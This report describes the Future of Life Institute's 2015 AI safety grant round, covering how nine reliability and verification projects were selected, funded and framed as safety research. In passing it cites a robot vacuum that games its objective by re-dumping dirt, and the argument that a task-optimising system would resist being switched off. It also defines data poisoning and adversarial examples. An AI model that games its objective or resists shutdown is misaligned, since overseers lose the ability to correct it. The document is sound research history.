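# Reliability and verification projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grant programme

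## What was the 2015 programme, and which projects dealt with reliability?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014 and originally based in Boston, that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. In 2015 it ran the first competitive, peer-reviewed grant programme for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. The money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 awards. Some went to lawyers, economists and philosophers. Nine went to computer scientists who approached safety as engineers and wanted systems that keep working when conditions change, detect their own likely errors, withstand attack, or come with a proof that they behave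 correctly.

### How the programme arose

The programme grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, paid for the conference. According to FLI's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, 79 people took part. They included Musk and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

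The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, the route to human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion" (machines improving themselves at a runaway pace), and law and ethics. No session focused mainly on software verification or attacks on learning systems. Of the nine researchers who later led reliability projects, only Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University is named in the caption of the group photograph. He sat on the law and ethics panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field.

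An open letter followed within days. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped to organise the conference, reported over 70 signatures on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the end of the year there were 8,600. The letter does not mention superintelligent machines, so researchers who doubted that anyone would ever build one could sign it. The prominent signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include both Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of disaster from advanced AI.

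On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, citing the letter as his reason. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) quotes him as saying that leading researchers had called AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Most of the money would go to technical work, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). FLI then published a call for proposals for what it described as the first wave of the programme. Researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could apply for projects of up to three years, starting on 1 September 2015.

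### The research priorities document and the call's four headings

A longer text set out the detail behind the letter, and FLI also based the grant programme on it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reproduces the version that *AI Magazine* printed in 2015. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of FLI. They took advice from people at the conference. Five of those they thank by name (Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman) won grants in July, as did Russell.

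The document's short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science, and its long-term half covers systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues claim only that the chance of such systems is more than negligible, and they compare research on them to insuring a house against fire. Both halves organise their computer science under four headings, which FLI reused, with their short explanations, in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015).

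Verification is "how to prove that a system satisfies certain desired formal properties", or "Did I build the system right?" The document's main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because the correctness of ordinary software is defined for a fixed, known machine, while a robot works in surroundings its designer only partly knows. Russell and colleagues suggest verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, so that engineers need not model the whole environment. They also suggest building the system from separate modules and combining guarantees about each. They cite André Platzer, who later led one of the nine projects, for his 2010 book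 on proofs about systems that mix software and physical motion.

Validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements also avoids unwanted behaviour: "Did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues connect it to verification through the general form of a verification theorem:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Such a theorem can be true and the system still harmful, either because φ does not hold in the real world or because the designer chose the wrong ψ. The document's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot does best by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof cannot reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which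 to check ψ.

The call defines security as "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". On this subject, Russell and colleagues write mostly about conventional computer security, such as exploitable bugs, intruder detection and malware analysis. They do not discuss attacks on the learning process, which Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne won his grant to study.

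The part of the call on control is about how people can keep meaningful control over an AI system once it is running. Its near-term examples include the handover between automated driving and a human driver. For the long term, it covers the argument that a system that picks the best actions for completing a task has reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including a person who wants to switch it off.

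### Basic terms

Engineers train a machine learning system on examples, called training data, such as a million photographs with the correct label for each. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until most of its answers are right. The engineers then measure its error on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. Usually they shuffle one large collection and split it, so both parts come from the same source. Statisticians call examples drawn separately from one unchanging source independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

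Under that assumption mathematicians can prove guarantees about error. The textbook case is an algorithm that picks one rule out of a finite set *H* after seeing *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error on those examples lies within ε of its true error, provided that

*n* ≥ ln(2|*H*| / δ) / (2ε²)

where |*H*| is the number of rules in the set. The difficulty is the size of *n*. A model with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. To pin down its error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 110 billion examples. Sharper bounds exist, but the problem is general. Russell and colleagues describe the necessary sample sizes as prohibitively large, and the i.i.d. setting as somewhat unrealistic to begin with.

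A deep network is a learning system that passes its input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function before passing them to the next layer. The network's rule for telling a cat from a dog is spread across the weights, often millions of them, and is not written down by anyone. The network typically outputs a score for each possible answer, and users tend to read the top score as confidence. Ordinary training does not ensure that this score drops when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

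Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an input and *y* is the correct answer, p(*x*, *y*) describes how often each pair occurs in the training data. Under distribution shift, the pairs in use follow a different distribution, q(*x*, *y*). For example, a pedestrian detector trained on photographs of sunny streets might later be used in snow. The pictures look different, but a person in the snow is still a person, so p(*x*) has changed while p(*y* | *x*), the relation between picture and correct answer, has not. This special case is called covariate shift. In the verification theorem, distribution shift is a failure of φ, so a guarantee that assumed one environment no longer applies in another. A high score on the original test data does not reveal this failure.

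An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Testing on ordinary photographs will not reveal this weakness, because ordinary changes in weather and lighting rarely produce the particular change an attacker would look for. An attacker with access to the training data can also use data poisoning, which means inserting items chosen to make the system learn the wrong thing.

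A formal proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions in a logical language with fixed rules. Because every step follows a rule, software called a theorem prover can check the whole proof. Testing a braking system at a thousand combinations of speed and distance covers only those thousand, while a proof covers every combination that satisfies its assumptions. However, writing the specification and the proof takes work, and the result is only as good as φ and ψ.

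### The nine projects

The table gives the nine reliability projects with the amounts that FLI recommended in its 2015 annual report.

| Project title | Leader | University | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems | Alex Aiken | Stanford University | $100,813 |
| Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | $200,000 |
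| Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents | Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | $250,000 |
| Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | $36,750 |
| Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | Fuxin Li | Georgia Institute of Technology | $121,642 |
| Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | Percy Liang | Stanford University | $255,160 |
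| Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 |
| Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | Benjamin Rubinstein | University of Melbourne | $98,532 |
| Towards Safer Inductive Learning | Brian Ziebart | University of Illinois at Chicago | $134,247 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,397,144** |

The nine reliability grants took about 29% of the money for the 32 project grants and 21% of everything on FLI's itemised lists. A single award of $1.5 million, for a strategic research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, was larger than all nine together. The reliability grants averaged about $155,000, close to the average of about $149,000 for all project grants. FLI had told applicants to expect roughly $100,000 to $500,000 per project. Most of the nine were near the bottom of that range, and Kumar's and Rubinstein's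 were below it.

FLI listed the awards alphabetically by leader, with the centre, the conferences and the education projects listed separately. This report instead groups them by subject, and the reliability group includes projects meant to maintain a system's performance, expose its failures, or prove something about it. Aiken, Ermon, Kumar and Platzer worked on proofs and guarantees. Dietterich, Li, Liang and Ziebart worked on learning systems that meet conditions they were not prepared for, and Rubinstein dealt with attackers. Compared with the call's headings, the group leans towards verification and has little on control, although Dietterich wanted his systems to behave cautiously and ask people for help.

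Three projects fall just outside the reliability group. Manuela Veloso's was about explanations, which help a person understand a decision but don't make the decision more reliable. Long Ouyang's used program synthesis (software that writes a program from a user's description or examples) to work out what the user wants. Daniel Weld's dealt with ethical constraints on which harms a planning system should avoid.

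Bas Steunebrink's project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, is harder to classify. He too wanted self-improving machines to stay safe, but he rejected formal proof as the method. In the project's summary, on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he argues that proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world incompletely, and that a machine relying on them runs into logical problems when it tries to trust its own successors. He proposed instead a machine that makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports. Kumar proposed to study the same logical problems by building toy agents that reason about their successors inside proof software. FLI funded both, and gave Steunebrink $196,650, more than five times Kumar's grant. Steunebrink's project is not counted among the nine because he aimed to shape a machine's growth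 through testing, not to produce a formal guarantee or a failure detector.

### How much money FLI awarded

Published totals for the round differ. In its call, FLI planned to give about $6 million of Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy followed the applications as they came in, concluded that good projects would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, so the two donors together provided up to $7,186,000. That sum probably explains both the "about $7 million" in FLI's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and the $7.1 million in the annual report. The $11 million in the announcement's title covers the whole programme, including $4 million that FLI kept back for later. FLI opened the second round in 2018 as the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*.

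The awards itemised in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is $481,170 less than the donors had made available. They consist of $4,756,023 for 32 project grants, $1,500,000 for Bostrom's centre and $448,807 for four conference and education grants. These 37 recipients were described in the announcement as "research teams", although five of the awards were not for research projects. Part of the gap may come from a condition on Musk's gift. FLI had to spread it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which was awkward when some teams wanted money for only one or two. But Open Philanthropy meant its own contribution to remove that difficulty, and it persuaded many of the shorter projects to spread their budgets over a longer period, so the condition cannot easily explain the whole gap.

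FLI's current page gives a still lower figure, $6.5 million for 37 researchers. This could be the amount FLI finally paid, since most payments in 2015 were first instalments. *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI's set of answers for applicants, had warned that a committee would review every multi-year grant annually and might end, reduce or increase it. The figure could as easily be a loose rounding of $6.7 million. The table shows the sums FLI recommended in 2015, so a team whose grant changed at renewal may have received more or less.

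## How were the proposals chosen?

FLI chose the projects in two stages. Applicants first sent in a short summary, and reviewers selected about a quarter of the applicants to write full proposals. Outside experts and then a panel judged those proposals in May and June 2015. FLI announced the winners less than six months after Musk's gift.

### From first proposal to award

First proposals were due on 1 March 2015. Applicants for a project grant wrote 300 to 500 words about the work and why it met the Future of Life Institute's two criteria, added up to 200 words on the budget, and attached a CV. Applicants who wanted to found a research centre could write up to 1,000 words. The institute did not require earlier publications on the subject, because it hoped to draw researchers into areas new to them. It did not require academic credentials either. According to the institute's *Grants F.A.Q*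 (2015), anyone could lead a project, but applicants who reached the second stage needed an institution to receive the money.

A panel assembled by FLI screened these summaries. FLI had planned to send invitations around 21 March. On 30 March, it reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that it had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million and had invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue. One person could submit several first proposals, but FLI would accept only one full proposal from any investigator or closely associated group.

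Full proposals were due on 17 May. They could run to 15 single-spaced pages, or 20 for a centre, and came with a technical abstract, a summary for lay readers, a detailed budget and the names of three suggested referees. Applicants also had to explain how the project fitted into their present research and list all other funding that senior team members held or had applied for, which let reviewers check whether an applicant was offering old work under a new name.

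Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A panel of scientists met in late June to rank the proposals and could adjust their budgets. FLI announced the results on 1 July. The grants were paid from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a charity pays out grants on someone else's recommendation. FLI's formal role was only to advise, so its lists give the amounts it "recommended".

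The annual report lists 16 grant reviewers but does not separate those who screened the summaries from those who read full proposals or sat on the final panel. FLI described its first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, "mostly professors and also some industry experts". If the 16 had shared the 300 summaries equally, with two readers for each, each person would have read about 38, or some 19,000 words. That is a manageable load, but 500 words is little evidence for judging a project of up to three years. The process was also cheap, as FLI's breakdown of its 2015 spending implies that peer review cost at most 2% of $2.9 million, or about $58,000.

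### The two criteria

FLI told reviewers to judge each proposal on whether it was "topical" and how "impactful" it was.

A proposal counted as topical if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI greatly surpassed the systems of the time. Applicants could meet this priority either by studying advanced future AI directly or by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. Most of the nine reliability projects relied on the second option. The clearest exception is Kumar's project on agents that reason about their own successors.

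Robustness and capability are hard to separate in practice. A pedestrian detector that works in snow is more robust than one that fails there, and it is also a better detector. FLI listed example questions but gave no test for such cases.

For impact, reviewers were to estimate the expected benefit per dollar. FLI named eight factors, without weights:

1. the intellectual merit, rigour and originality of the work
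2. the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success, so that a risky project could do well if its possible payoff was very high
3. the chance that the research would open fruitful new lines of inquiry
4. whether the team could do the work in the time available
5. the qualifications of the leader and the team for this topic
6. the part the grant might play in someone's career
7. cost effectiveness, measured by scientific return per dollar and not per proposal
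8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public.

The second and seventh factors can favour different projects. Suppose that one project costs $250,000 and has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, while another costs $100,000 and has an 80% chance of a result worth 10. The first has the higher expected payoff, at 10 units against 8. But $500,000 would pay for two projects of the first kind, with a total expected payoff of 20, or five of the second, with a total of 40. A panel that follows the per-dollar rule will often prefer small, safe projects, even though FLI had said that it welcomed risky ones. Nobody can measure scientific value this precisely, so reviewers had to rely on their judgement.

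FLI also expected to spend roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but said the actual split would depend on the quality of the applications. Bostrom's centre alone received 22% of the itemised total, close to the share expected for policy. The four conference and education grants made up less than 7%, under half the share FLI had expected for education.

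### Work that other funders would not pay for

FLI wanted to fund research that would not happen otherwise. It wrote in its call for proposals that a good candidate for its grants would "generally not be a good candidate" for funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) or corporate research budgets, and vice versa. NSF is the main American funder of basic research in computer science, and DARPA funds advanced technology for the military.

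FLI probably took this rule from an earlier funder. Two of FLI's founders, Tegmark and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, had set up the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in 2006 to support speculative physics. FQxI's *FAQs* contains an almost identical sentence, with the Department of Energy in place of DARPA, and lists all of FLI's eight impact factors except outreach. The wording is older than FLI's call, since it also appears in Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, a copy of an FQxI call. TRDF's notice of that call, *Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi)*, gives a deadline of January 2013 and the same first stage as FLI's: a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV.

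The rule made good sense in physics. Aguirre wrote in a guest post for the physicist Sean Carroll's blog, published as Carroll and Aguirre's *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, that national agencies tended to avoid research that was speculative or "too philosophical", so physicists could not get paid to study the deepest questions.

The rule favouring work that NSF would not fund suited the reliability projects less well, because software verification was already an established academic subject. Applicants had to show that their work was sound enough to impress expert reviewers but unusual enough that NSF would pass it over. FLI did not make the rule absolute and acknowledged "inevitable overlaps".

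FLI also tried to keep out researchers who merely relabelled what they were already doing. Its questions and answers for applicants included a question from an imaginary academic who hoped to repackage a mainstream research programme. FLI called this "fishing for money" and replied that it would not fund such proposals, nor renew any that it had funded by mistake. The rule is hard to apply because the best-qualified applicant for a verification project has usually worked on verification for years. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* recorded growing concern among its staff about this kind of proposal.

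FLI's 15% cap on overhead also differed from the usual terms of an American government grant. Overhead is the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings, administration and other general costs. FQxI has the same limit and defines it as 15% of direct costs, the money spent on the research itself. On that definition, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for research. A university that charges federal agencies 55%, a fairly ordinary American rate, would need about $337,000 to do the same work. The cap therefore left more of the budget for research, but some universities had to accept less than they usually charged, and applicants had to arrange this with their own administrators.

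### The odds

According to the annual report, 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Other FLI documents give slightly different figures. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, wrote of "almost 300" proposals, and the March post put the requests at about $100 million. On the annual report's figures, 37 awards among 300 applicants is a success rate of about 12%. FLI said it had awarded $7.1 million, which is 6.8% of the money requested, but the same report itemises $6.7 million, which is 6.4%.

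The success rate in dollars is about half the rate in applicants because the average request was about $350,000, while the average award was about $181,000, even with Bostrom's $1.5 million included. The gap may be due partly to cuts by the panel and partly to a preference for cheaper proposals. FLI has not published the amounts that the winners first asked for.

Most of the selection happened at the first stage, when applicants were judged on a page of text. If a quarter of 300 applicants went through, about 75 were invited to write full proposals, and 37 awards would mean that almost half of them succeeded. The success rate was slightly higher among those who stayed to the end, because some finalists withdrew.

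### Open Philanthropy's money and influence

Open Philanthropy's staff described their part in the process in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) and again in the 2017 update. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. Based on this reading, Open Philanthropy told FLI around May that it planned to give at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel meeting in late June and decided there to give $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

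Open Philanthropy's grant was about 16.5% of the money available. It estimated in 2017 that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Its grant divided by eight is about $148,000, almost exactly the average project award. But its staff did not claim that all eight would have gone unfunded without the grant, since FLI might have funded some by cutting the grants of others.

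Amodei also sat on the review panel. At the end of the first round he argued for 11 proposals, and 10 of them went through. Open Philanthropy had the impression, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy does not say whether the four winners were among the eight projects that had been below the funding line, so if its estimates are right, between 8 and 12 of the 37 awards depended on its money or its adviser.

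Four successes out of ten is not far below the rate of about one in two for all finalists. This suggests that the first screening was fairly rough, since proposals the other reviewers would have dropped did nearly as well as the rest once the panel had full texts to read. The roughly 225 proposals that FLI turned away in March probably included other fundable projects. But the evidence is weak, because ten is a small number and Amodei presumably chose the best of the proposals that were about to fail. He also sat on the panel, so the second judgement was not independent of the first.

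Lempel also rearranged several budgets to fit the equal yearly instalments of Musk's gift. The 2017 update estimates that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without this work.

Some of the people who ran or funded the process had ties to applicants. GiveWell's 2015 account lists many of these ties. Five applicants had worked for or been associated with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a GiveWell analyst who took part in decisions about the grant was a research associate. That analyst was also a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI administer the round and had co-written its research priorities. Two proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

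Russell and Francesca Rossi were members of FLI's scientific advisory board when Musk made his gift, according to the January press release that Siegel reported. They won the two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000. Both were prominent researchers, and Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so expert reviewers might well have ranked them highly in any competition. But neither the call nor FLI's answers to applicants includes a rule on conflicts of interest, and outsiders cannot check how the panel handled these two applications.

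Open Philanthropy thought the panel's recommendations reflected the quality of the proposals and did not unduly favour either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. This is the best account of the panel's work from outside FLI, but Open Philanthropy was a funder and had helped to make the decisions. FLI staff reviewed both of its write-ups before publication. By 2017 Dewey had joined Open Philanthropy, and its second assessment is based largely on his impressions and Lempel's.

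### What went wrong

Open Philanthropy also noted some faults, which it considered minor compared with FLI's strengths. Most came from haste and FLI's lack of experience with grant competitions in computer science. Some applicants were unsure which kinds of research were eligible, and others did not know whether or when to negotiate the 15% limit with their universities. Open Philanthropy's advisers also heard from applicants who were worried about who was on the review panel, but the 2017 update does not describe their concerns.

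The most serious complaint was about money. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists to say that a low budget would improve their chances. It expected a "much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and another significant increase for $100,000 projects. At the end of the email, which GiveWell quotes in a note, FLI urged finalists to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". FLI argued that a small grant now could lead to a larger one later, and that its low overhead made each dollar go further. In its main text, GiveWell describes the advice a little differently, as a preference for proposals under $100,000.

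The awards are consistent with the email's advice. Five of the 32 project grants lie between $98,400 and $100,813, including two reliability projects, Aiken's and Rubinstein's. Seven more are smaller. Only three exceed $250,000, and the largest is well short of $500,000, the top of the range that FLI had advertised in January. The cluster near $100,000 is hard to explain by chance, since research costs do not naturally come to that figure. Some applicants probably set their budgets to match the email. Others may have aimed at $100,000 because it was the bottom of the advertised range, or the panel may have cut their budgets. The awards do not show that smaller proposals won more often, because there are no published figures on the size of the losing proposals.

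Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor with a grant of this size could add some safety work to an existing laboratory but could not build a group around it.

For some applicants, the effort was out of proportion to the reward. A full proposal could take 15 pages, for about an even chance of winning a grant that might be $100,000. Open Philanthropy spoke to several finalists who were thinking of withdrawing for this reason, and all of them stayed. Others withdrew, including some strong applicants from leading institutions. Open Philanthropy's staff never learned why, but they suspected that budget pressure had contributed.

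They also thought that the withdrawals might partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, which was then advancing quickly. Of the 37 award titles, only Li's mentions deep networks, though projects on machine learning in general may well apply to them too. Still, this was a significant gap for a programme that hoped to make future AI systems safe.

Relations between the two funders were sometimes difficult as well. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money and also needed its frank advice. Before the second round, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found them strong overall, but counted significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They also admitted that they had not told FLI how much time they needed to review its press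 release, which caused a misunderstanding when the awards were announced.

### What is not public

FLI has published the winners' summaries and most of their technical abstracts, but not their full proposals. A few grantees released some of the text. For instance, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) linked to part of the proposal that won $49,310 for Grace's forecasting project. The rejected proposals are confidential. Open Philanthropy saw them but has said it cannot share them. The reviewers' scores and the panel's written reports and final ranking are also unpublished.

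FLI keeps the names of its outside reviewers secret, as scientific funders usually do, and it has not published a full list of the panel that met in June. Amodei is the only member whom Open Philanthropy names. Neither organisation has identified the eight projects that were below the line or the four that Amodei rescued, so any of the nine reliability projects could be among them. Without the list of applicants, outsiders also can't explain the shortage of deep learning, because they can't tell how many researchers in that field applied, how many gave up, and how many the reviewers turned down.

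## How did academics present their work as safety research?

A full proposal included a lay summary and a technical abstract of up to 200 words each, and the Future of Life Institute has published both online for all nine reliability projects. These texts show how the researchers connected their subjects to AI safety, but not how they first persuaded the reviewers in March.

The nine academics differed in how often they used the word "safe" and in what they meant by it. Platzer used "safe" or a related word, such as "unsafe" or "safety", nine times in his two texts, and Dietterich used one six times. Ermon, Kumar and Liang each did so four times, and Ziebart once. Aiken, Li and Rubinstein never did, although Li called his confidence estimates "safeguards". Platzer used the word as engineers of cars and aircraft do, for systems that do not cause accidents. Liang used it for the range of conditions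 in which a learned model should still be suitable. Kumar asked when a machine may trust another machine's proof that an action is safe.

### The arguments in the nine texts

Ziebart and Liang both presented a standard assumption of learning algorithms, that future data will resemble past data, as a hazard. Ziebart began by observing that people often answer "I don't know", which is a safe thing to say. He wrote that existing systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where a person would be less sure. Liang gave the example of a self-driving car that does well in most conditions and very badly in a natural disaster, and warned that such failures "are often silent and difficult to diagnose".

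Statisticians already knew that the assumption could fail. It is a safety problem because a machine may act on the wrong answer before anyone notices. Ziebart, Liang and the other seven based their case on reasoning about what could go wrong, and none of them mentioned an actual accident of this kind.

Several researchers used cars and robots as examples. Ermon wrote that a self-driving car has to estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross, and that existing methods cannot rule out "catastrophic failures". Li imagined a robot that holds back from a dangerous manoeuvre because its vision system reports low confidence. Platzer's project was specifically about cars, aircraft and robots, whereas neither Ermon nor Li proposed methods specific to driving or robotics.

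The difference affects how much each project could improve safety. Ermon wrote in his abstract that safety depends on accurate models as well as sound reasoning, and he proposed to work on the reasoning. A car using his methods might correctly calculate from its model the probability that a pedestrian will cross, and still hit someone because the model was inaccurate.

Li wanted to predict when a network will fail, and also to find training procedures that need less manual tuning. The second aim is hard to call safety research, because easier training mostly makes deep learning cheaper and more capable, and FLI had said that it was not funding work on capability. The project's title, "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", describes only the first aim.

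Aiken conceded that the risks of future AI are "extremely hard to characterize", but he expected any future AI system to be complex software that depends on advanced mathematics and has bugs that are hard to notice. For example, a program that should report a probability of 0.70 might report 0.66 because of a coding error. It would not crash, and 0.66 looks as plausible as 0.70, so a tester might never notice. Aiken concluded that developers should prove such programs correct and maintain the proofs along with the code.

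This explains well why testing is not enough, but it is a weaker argument that the bugs are dangerous. If a system degrades gracefully when its code contains errors, many of those errors may do little harm.

Rubinstein listed technologies already in use, including smartphones, glucose monitors and the systems that defend critical infrastructure, and warned that attackers could exploit their ability to learn. He made no claim about future AI. He called his proposed software "a first step towards general-purpose, secure machine learning". FLI used similar wording, but it meant first steps towards keeping very advanced AI safe, while Rubinstein meant better security for learning systems in general.

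Kumar was the only one of the nine to start his argument from machines smarter than people. He reasoned that such machines might come about by improving themselves, and that a well-designed one should change itself only if it knows the new version will act safely. That requires it to trust a successor at least as capable as itself, which raises the logical problems that Steunebrink's rival project was meant to avoid. Kumar's argument applies only to machines that can justify their actions by formal proof, an ability he thought highly reliable AI systems were likely to have.

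### How far FLI invited these arguments

Under the Future of Life Institute's call, any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, even if no list mentioned its topic. The call accepted work on near-term problems, so applicants did not need to write about superintelligence. A longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, gave more examples.

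The research priorities document had already presented much of this work as safety research. Russell and colleagues had a version online by 23 January 2015, more than five weeks before first proposals were due. Several of the nine projects correspond to particular passages in the published article:

- Aiken's project addresses what Russell and colleagues call the standard problem of proving that a piece of software correctly implements its algorithm.
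- Platzer's field, the theory of systems that combine computing with physical motion, is "highly relevant" in their view.
- Kumar's problem, how to verify a system that modifies itself, is in their section on long-term verification, where they say it is not yet clear whether anyone can solve it.

Other matches are looser. In their long-term section on validity, Russell and colleagues ask how a system's understanding of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations. Ziebart and Liang both studied new situations, but only Liang touched on human concepts, when he noted that a car might pass its tests without understanding the values behind the behaviour its designers wanted. Russell and colleagues also mention anomaly detection as a possible aid in confining an AI system that might misbehave, whereas Dietterich wanted the AI system itself to detect anomalies in its surroundings.

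These matches do not prove that the applicants tailored their proposals to the funder. Russell and colleagues published the article in *AI Magazine* on 31 December 2015, six months after the awards, and its wording may differ from what applicants saw in January. Researchers in the same field also tend to describe its problems in similar terms, and Dietterich had commented on an early version of the article.

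FLI gave priority to near-term problems only if they were a first step towards long-term solutions, but few of the nine explained in public why theirs was. Aiken did, with an argument that applied to any future AI system. Dietterich called his problem "a critical challenge for future AI systems", and Liang hoped to lay the groundwork for a new generation of systems that are safe by design, but neither explained how his methods would carry over to much more capable machines. The full proposals may have included more explanation.

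### The nine leaders' research before 2015

The table sets the main published research of each leader before 2015 against the proposal.

| Leader | Main research before 2015 | Proposal to FLI | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken | Automatic analysis of programs, compilers, parallel programming | Formal proofs that programs for calculating probabilities are correct | AI programs as the subject, and formal proof as the standard |
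| Dietterich | Combining several learned models, learning by trial and error, ecology | Systems that detect what their designers did not foresee and act cautiously | Unforeseen events became the main subject |
| Ermon | Estimating very large sums by random hashing | Fast probabilistic reasoning with certificates of accuracy | Mainly the application to autonomous agents |
| Kumar | Formally verified compilers and proof software | Toy agents that reason about their own successors | Similar tools, new subject |
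| Li | Finding and recognising objects in images and video | Predicting when a deep network is wrong | Confidence as well as accuracy |
| Liang | Translating questions into database queries, models with hidden variables | Learners that tolerate new conditions and detect their own failures | More emphasis on changed conditions and failure detection |
| Platzer | Proofs about systems that combine software and motion | Less laborious proofs for such systems when they include AI | Greater emphasis on AI components |
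| Rubinstein | Attacks on spam filters and network monitors, privacy | General software for finding attacks on learning systems | One general tool in place of separate studies |
| Ziebart | Predicting people's behaviour, learning from unrepresentative samples | Worst-case prediction under covariate shift | Different costs for different mistakes |

Ziebart's proposal was among the closest to earlier work. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Anqi Liu and Ziebart had trained a classifier for covariate shift by optimizing its performance in the worst case consistent with its training data. His FLI abstract applies the same idea to tasks in which some mistakes cost more than others. Ermon could also build on an earlier method, from *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (2013), which he published with Carla Gomes, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman. The paper gives a way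 to estimate enormous sums and a proof that the estimate is very probably within a fixed factor of the true value.

Platzer said openly that he was continuing his earlier work. He proposed to extend KeYmaera, his verification software, which had already been used to analyse the safety of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. That analysis had taken considerable effort, and the new project was meant to make such work easier. Rubinstein had studied how attackers could poison a detector that monitors network traffic. He now wanted software that would search for weaknesses in many kinds of learning system.

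Aiken and Kumar moved further from their previous subjects. Aiken, an expert on ordinary software, proposed to verify AI algorithms, each of which needs its own branch of mathematics. Kumar had helped build CakeML, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a formal proof of correctness. He proposed applying the same kind of proof software to imaginary agents.

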